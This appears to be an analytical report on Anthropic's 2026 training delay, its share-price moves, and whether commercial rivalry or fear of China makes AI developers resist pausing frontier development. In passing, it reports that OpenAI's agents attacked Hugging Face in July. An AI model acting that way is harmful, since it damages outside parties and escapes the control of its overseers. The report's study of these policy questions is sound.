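In September, by contrast, AI infrastructure shares had fallen after Amodei called for the industry to slow down in his first essay. He asked for much the same in the second, with more detail about the laws he wanted. Investors may have reacted differently partly because, in the meantime, developers had kept releasing models and OpenAI had restarted training within 11 days. They may have stopped expecting a general slowdown, and a six-week delay at one company would hardly affect orders for chips.

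On the day Anthropic announced that its new model would be late, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose after the investment bank Jefferies ranked Google's new Gemini Neon model among the best available. Part of the gain may also have come from Alphabet's stake in Anthropic.

Rumours of a breakthrough fit that day's gains better. Over the weekend, people in the industry had claimed that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break common forms of encryption. On Monday, Reuters reported that the company planned an announcement on the security of post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, considers the rumours the most important of several causes. The large gains at Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike support his view, because governments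 and companies would have to spend money on security if their encryption became unsafe.

The delay saved too little to explain the $190 billion rise. If Anthropic used idle training chips in place of half of the expensive short-term computing it had been buying, it would save about $1.2 billion in six weeks, less than 1% of the rise. Investors could have taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic would spend more cautiously, but its compute commitments had not changed.

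AI shares were also recovering from a steep fall. Anthropic rose 10.98% on Friday 27 November, before the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). Early reports put the Nasdaq Composite's gain that day at 2.31%. If Anthropic had moved as strongly with the index on Monday as on Friday, it would have risen about 7%, a little under half its actual gain. The relationship isn't stable, though, since Anthropic fell on the day Huang's return to Nvidia lifted most technology shares.

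Funds that track MSCI's indexes also had to buy Anthropic shares around then. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) gives 1 December as the date the shares joined, so much of the buying probably came near Monday's close. But investors knew about the addition in advance and could have bought earlier. SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026), so joining an index does not guarantee a gain.

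MarketBeat reports that an analyst at GF Securities estimated Anthropic's sales run rate could approach $89.1 billion by December, 10% more than at the end of October. MarketBeat's automated summary lists this estimate and the MSCI purchases as positive for the shares, and the delay as negative.

The timing of the rise also suggests that the delay was not its main cause. Nolan's report implies that the essay was public before the market opened, but the shares opened at $96.71, only a third of the way to the day's full gain. They were up 10.5% shortly before 1 p.m., according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026), and kept climbing until the close. Investors can read an essay in minutes, whereas rumours and index purchases can push a price up all day.

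Some commentators thought the safety measures helped. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) suggests that Amodei's plan eased some investors' worries about how Anthropic develops its models. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), another German article, mentions the idea that a cautious company will be better placed with regulators, but warns that outsiders can't know what moved the price. Neither offers evidence that investors bought for these reasons. The rebound and the encryption reports probably account for most of the rise, and the delay could have added or subtracted a few points.

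### The price after 30 November

The shares dipped by about 2% in early trading on 1 December, then closed at $111.78 on 2 December and $121.04 the next day. finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Soaring Again* (2026) links the gain on 3 December to the US National Security Agency, which had urged operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum encryption immediately. The agency mentioned discoveries by unnamed frontier AI companies, and Anthropic seemed to be one of them. By early afternoon that day, Anthropic was up 6.9%, while the Nasdaq Composite was up 0.5%. Encryption news therefore lifted the shares on a day with no announcement about training, which strengthens the case that it also lifted them on 30 November.

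That night, news that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December briefly took the price to $125.25. It then fell as low as $115.11 after the Journal's report on OpenAI's stalled revenue, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). Investors apparently took a weak quarter at Anthropic's closest rival as a warning about the whole industry rather than as good news for Anthropic. If they reacted to a pause in the same way, the paused developer's rivals would not necessarily gain value.

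Anthropic's shares fell more than 10% on their second day of trading (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*) and 26.5% in the first four days after listing. Swings this large make it hard to see the effect of any single decision, and The Standard notes that investors have only a short record from which to judge the company. Later prices won't isolate the effect of the delay either, because up to 303 million more shares could become available for sale on 15 December and JPMorgan expects funds that track the Nasdaq 100 to buy more than $12 billion of the stock.

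### Why customers saw so little

OpenAI and Anthropic both had other new models to sell. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 between 1 September and 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, one before and one after the model it shelved. Customers of either company had to wait less than 11 weeks for a new model.

The training halts were also too short to measurably affect sales. If OpenAI's September halt had delayed its next model by the full 11 days, and its revenue had eroded in the same way as in the estimate for Anthropic, OpenAI would have lost about $17 million, roughly three hours of its revenue. Even the 5% loss estimated for a six-week pause would be hard to see at a company whose run rate had just grown by 14% in a month.

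The two companies also chose what to stop and when. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning when Astra was almost ready to sell, and Anthropic delayed pretraining just after raising more than $80 billion and releasing a new Fable. A developer is more likely to pause when pausing costs less, so the 2026 pauses probably cost less than the same interruption would have at a worse moment, such as Anthropic's weak summer.

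Anthropic's delay could still become a better test of what a pause costs. If the company extends the delay several months past January and its rivals keep to their schedules, it may have to sell an ageing model against newer ones in 2027. The quarterly accounts it must now publish as a listed company would then show whether sales slowed.

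## Whether lost business or security fears drive resistance to pausing

In the autumn of 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for frontier development to slow down, but neither was willing to slow down alone for long. Their reasons for refusing affect what could change their minds. A developer that mainly fears losing customers to other American companies should welcome a law that slows them all, while one that mainly fears China should oppose that law because Chinese companies would be free to carry on.

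### The reasons people give

Amodei puts security first. In his November essay he called a pause undesirable because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI before democracies do. He also argued that AI will bring great benefits and that developers can build it safely, and promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Donald Trump says the United States must keep its lead over China. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports that Trump urged companies to carry on as before. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to advise Trump on AI, told CBS News that if America paused all development, the Chinese would "race ahead".

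Critics inside the laboratories describe a race between American companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton business school objected that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

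Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom". He argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, also combine commercial and security concerns. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, they look at AI through "three overlapping lenses: commercial, national, and human". They want shared safety standards so that more cautious companies are not at a "competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable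 standards.

Altman and Brockman describe what economists call a collective action problem. Suppose two developers would both prefer a joint pause to a race. Each would do worst by pausing while the other carried on, and neither can check what the other is doing, so both carry on. The same reasoning applies to the United States and China. An executive can therefore honestly describe the fear of pausing alone in either commercial or security terms, but removing it would take restraint by rival companies in the first case and by a rival country in the second.

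### The claim that leaders would gain

Some critics think the leading companies want a slowdown because it would help them. Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the American housing crash of 2008, called the idea "self-serving", according to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*. He argued that Chinese and open-source developers were eroding the leaders' advantage, and that slower progress would make it harder for challengers to catch up. Vanguardia's *Crisis de gigantes en IA es ‘pura exageración y palabrería’* (2026) reports that in his post of 13 September he also claimed that companies preparing to sell shares benefit from calling their products dangerously powerful, and that an announced slowdown could disguise a real slowdown in their growth.

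Anthropic's growth had slowed that summer, but the company published its third-quarter sales within two months of Amodei's essay, so the slowdown would not have stayed hidden for long. Tom's Guide also notes that Anthropic has spent years warning about catastrophic risks and asking for regulation. It could still have had a commercial motive for repeating the warnings in September, but it didn't invent them to sell shares.

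Burry's main claim depends on who would have to slow down. If only the American closed developers slowed down, open-weight developers abroad would keep catching up, and the leaders would still lose about a fifth of their sales over a year, according to the earlier estimate. The leaders would benefit only if the slowdown also held back their followers, either because the rules covered those followers too or because they had no newer closed models to learn from.

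*Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion article on the conservative website Townhall, describes how American rules could hold back companies that trail the leading AI developers. Regulatory capture is an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. The article argues that a large company can easily afford the fixed cost of audits but a startup can't, and that approval rules based on model size would favor Anthropic. It names Meta as the most exposed competitor, because Meta's open models would otherwise catch up. But such rules would do little to hold back Moonshot or DeepSeek unless they also stopped American companies from running Chinese models.

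Sacks made the same accusation in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, saying they had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He called their request for an antitrust exemption an attempt to form a cartel. He also thought slowing down would be good business, since customers want predictable models and a developer could face enormous claims if its product enabled a damaging cyberattack. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, adds that strict European product liability rules take effect on 9 December. If Sacks is right, commercial pressure also gives developers reasons to slow down.

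A company trying to capture its regulator would probably want federal rules that override state laws and protect it from lawsuits. Amodei opposed both in November, when he wrote, as quoted by thezvi, that compliance with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Anthropic's lobbying gave critics more evidence for their suspicions. A draft bill it was promoting in Congress leaked in October, and one of its lobbyists then promised to revise the draft, including on whether federal rules would override state ones, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News cites, doubts the accusation of regulatory capture because industries usually capture their regulators over many years and out of public view. The leaked draft is a reason for suspicion,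 but nobody has shown that Anthropic wants a slowdown to hold back its competitors.

### What the companies wrote into their policies

Safety policies are better evidence than essays, because writing one forces a company to decide what it will do when caution would hurt the company. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed theirs to account for less careful rivals.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before the company releases a model with dangerous capabilities, and also during development for the most dangerous capabilities. In April 2025, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) added that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". If it did, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk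 of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy. The old policy had committed it to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, which could have meant pausing. Under the new one, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The July update, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and states of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out commitments that depend on what competitors do.

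Anthropic says that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that he saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

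The old pledge was weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by one of the people responsible for the change, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic also made the change because reaching a danger threshold could force a costly delay, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that its models had reached one. This is unusually good evidence of commercial pressure, since Anthropic had nothing to gain by admitting that its judgement might be biased.

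Both companies' provisions apply to American rivals as well as foreign ones. OpenAI's clause covers any "frontier AI developer", so Meta or xAI could trigger it as easily as DeepSeek. Anthropic's argument is about developers with weak protections in any country. If the two companies had been worried only about China, they could have promised to keep their safeguards whatever American rivals did and made an exception for Chinese ones.

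Anthropic's prospectus warned that safety measures could slow the company's capability gains relative to its rivals, but this is weaker evidence. Companies going public routinely list many risks, Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News. Anthropic's list takes up nearly a third of its 335-page filing. Shareholders may sue if a company leaves out a risk that later materialises, so lawyers include almost everything. The warning shows that Anthropic thought this slowdown was possible, not that it makes decisions on that basis.

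Executives' public explanations are unreliable evidence of their motives. "We would lose to China" is a more attractive reason for refusing to pause than "we would lose customers", especially to politicians, so an executive with both reasons will tend to give the first. OpenAI's claim that its September halt had a "real competitive cost" also serves its interests, because it supports the company's request for rules that bind everyone. Better evidence comes from what people do when the two motives would lead them to act differently.

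### Four tests

The table sets out four questions and the answer that each motive would lead one to expect.

| Question | If lost business is the main reason | If national security is the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do people with no model revenue also resist? | Rarely | Yes, especially in government |
| Do companies accept rules that bind American rivals but not China? | Yes, if their main competitors are American | Only if something else holds China back |
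| Does resistance grow as the lead shrinks? | Yes, whoever is catching up | Yes, but only when China is catching up |
| Do objections fade when sales are protected? | Yes | No |

### Resistance from people who sell no models

The Trump administration resists slowing down even though it earns nothing from selling AI models. It has also shown little concern for Anthropic's sales. In February Trump announced that he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeal panel upheld the designation in September.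 Anthropic warned investors that the dispute might lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases.

Lost business therefore can't explain the administration's position, and fear of China can't fully explain it. A government that cared above all about its lead over China would have had good reason to keep using one of the two strongest American developers. Control over how the military could use the models seems to have mattered more.

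Sacks's two statements in September raise a similar doubt. On the 13th he encouraged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down, and the next day he warned that pausing all development would let China race ahead. He may have thought that only a general halt would do harm, but by his own account those two companies are the frontier, so the American lead would also shrink if they slowed down. His only consistent objections were to new government rules and to letting competitors coordinate.

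Meta, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, is the other useful case. In August, the month of OpenAI's first halt, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay that argued for nearly the opposite. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) reports that he wanted superintelligent AI to reach individuals as widely as possible, so that a few companies or governments would not control it. Meta had little model revenue to protect, but it was behind, and open models weaken competitors that charge for theirs. A company can therefore have business reasons to resist a slowdown even if it would lose no sales.

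### Rules that would bind only American developers

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for rules that would not bind China. Under Amodei's September plan, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, while governments separately sought an agreement with authoritarian states. He wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in order, so Chinese agreement was not a condition. His November proposals were for American law. If fear of China had been decisive, he would have had reason to insist that China act first.

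His plan does try to hold China back by keeping American restrictions on the export of advanced chips, and thezvi reports that he supports three bills on the subject. thezvi reads him as believing that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. These positions are consistent with sincere worry about China. But chip restrictions also slow the companies that undercut Claude's prices, so someone worried only about Anthropic's sales would ask for them too.

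OpenAI addressed its November proposal to every frontier laboratory and did not make Chinese participation a condition. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the proposal also did not say where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI gives up very little by supporting a rule in that form.

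The same problem affects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The companies' proposals are better explained by fear of American rivals than by fear of China, but none of the companies has yet been subject to a binding American limit while Chinese developers continued their work.

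### Shrinking leads

The two policy changes suggest that companies become less willing to bind themselves as competition intensifies. Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, a year in which its sales were $41 million. OpenAI added its clause about rivals less than three months after DeepSeek released R1. Anthropic dropped its pledge on 24 February 2026, the same month that two different rivals took the top score on Epoch AI's index. By then, Anthropic's quarterly sales were more than a hundred times its sales for all of 2023, so it had far more revenue to lose.

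From the summer of 2026, the same companies became more willing to accept limits on everyone. Amodei made his proposal towards the end of a quarter in which Anthropic had lost ground to OpenAI, and Altman and Brockman published theirs after two months of flat revenue. This timing fits Burry's theory better than the idea that a shrinking lead only increases resistance, because a leader that is losing its advantage has more to gain from a rule that holds everyone in place.

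The growing danger from AI could also explain the same timing. Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was dealing with the consequences of that attack when it halted training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had agreed on shared safety standards, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). The danger and the competition increased in the same few months, so the dates can't show which of them changed the companies' position.

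The American government's position is even weaker evidence of which motive drives resistance. In 2025, well before Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models, politicians tried to stop states from regulating AI. Resistance in Washington doesn't seem to have depended on how close China was to catching up.

### Protected sales

Both companies object less to pausing when their rivals would have to slow down too, as the commercial explanation predicts. They also chose to pause when it would cost them relatively little, and Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its delay, according to UA.News.

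Anthropic has sometimes accepted a loss without any such protection. It refused the Pentagon's terms although it lost federal customers as a result and might frighten away others. Its November delay bound no rival, even though thezvi had concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down alone. OpenAI also stopped training in September without knowing what standards its competitors followed. Despite commercial pressure, the companies can evidently pause for a few weeks and make some expensive decisions of principle. Neither has paused for six months or a year without a similar commitment from its rivals.

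Protecting sales might not be enough to win support for a complete stop. Amodei gave three objections to a pause, and an agreement that included China would address only the one about authoritarian states. thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it covered every relevant developer, and suspects he would not. If that suspicion is right, Amodei's belief in the benefits of AI explains part of his position, and neither lost business nor China fully explains it.

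The government has objected to a pause even when someone has offered to protect sales. Antitrust law is one of the main obstacles to a joint slowdown, since competitors that agree to limit their products may be breaking it. Amodei asked the government to help with this, and Sacks rejected the request. If the administration had mainly wanted to spare American companies a loss, it could have let them coordinate.

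### Why the motives are hard to separate

The strongest open-weight rivals are mostly Chinese, so measures that widen the gap with them, such as chip restrictions or a ban on distillation, would help with both the commercial and security threats. Support for these measures is therefore weak evidence of which threat a person cares about more.

Commercial and security interests also depend on each other. Developers pay for much of their research with revenue from sales and money from investors, who expect future sales. This gives an official who cares only about security a reason to want Anthropic to prosper. It also means that an Anthropic executive could truthfully cite competition with China even if sales were their only concern.

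Closed developers' response to Meta's Muse Spark Open should make their motives easier to separate, because the model competes with Claude on price but comes from an American company. If they tried as hard to restrict American open-weight models as Chinese ones, rivalry with China could not be the reason. But their motive could still be either lost business or safety, since criminals could download powerful American models too. OpenAI and Anthropic differ on publishing models. OpenAI has released two open-weight models and Anthropic none, according to TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future*, in which Altman objects to trading away liberty for safety.

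### Companies, investors and governments

Lost business is probably the main reason companies refuse a long pause alone, and the rivals they worry about most are other American closed developers. The policy clauses do not distinguish between Chinese and American competitors, and both companies have proposed limits that would not bind China. Security is probably a sincere part of Amodei's opposition to stopping altogether, as is a belief that Anthropic must stay near the frontier to influence how others build AI. That belief is neither a commercial nor a national reason, although staying near the frontier depends on commercial success.

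Investors' reasons for resisting a pause are almost entirely commercial, but they have not resisted much. Their public complaints about Anthropic concerned growth, competition and price, and its shares rose on the day it announced its delay. Asianet Newsable noted before the listing that a slower development cycle could save billions in training costs as well as give rivals a chance to narrow Anthropic's lead. Investors would probably object more to a one-year pause that only Anthropic observed, but none has had to react to one.

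In the American government, fear of falling behind China and dislike of regulation explain the resistance to pausing better than concern for any developer's revenue. The administration damaged Anthropic's business over a military dispute and refused to help the leading companies coordinate. It may still want American companies to dominate the world AI market, and officials who talk about "the lead" rarely separate commercial dominance from military strength. A law protecting developers' sales would probably win over many executives but would be much less likely to change the administration's mind.
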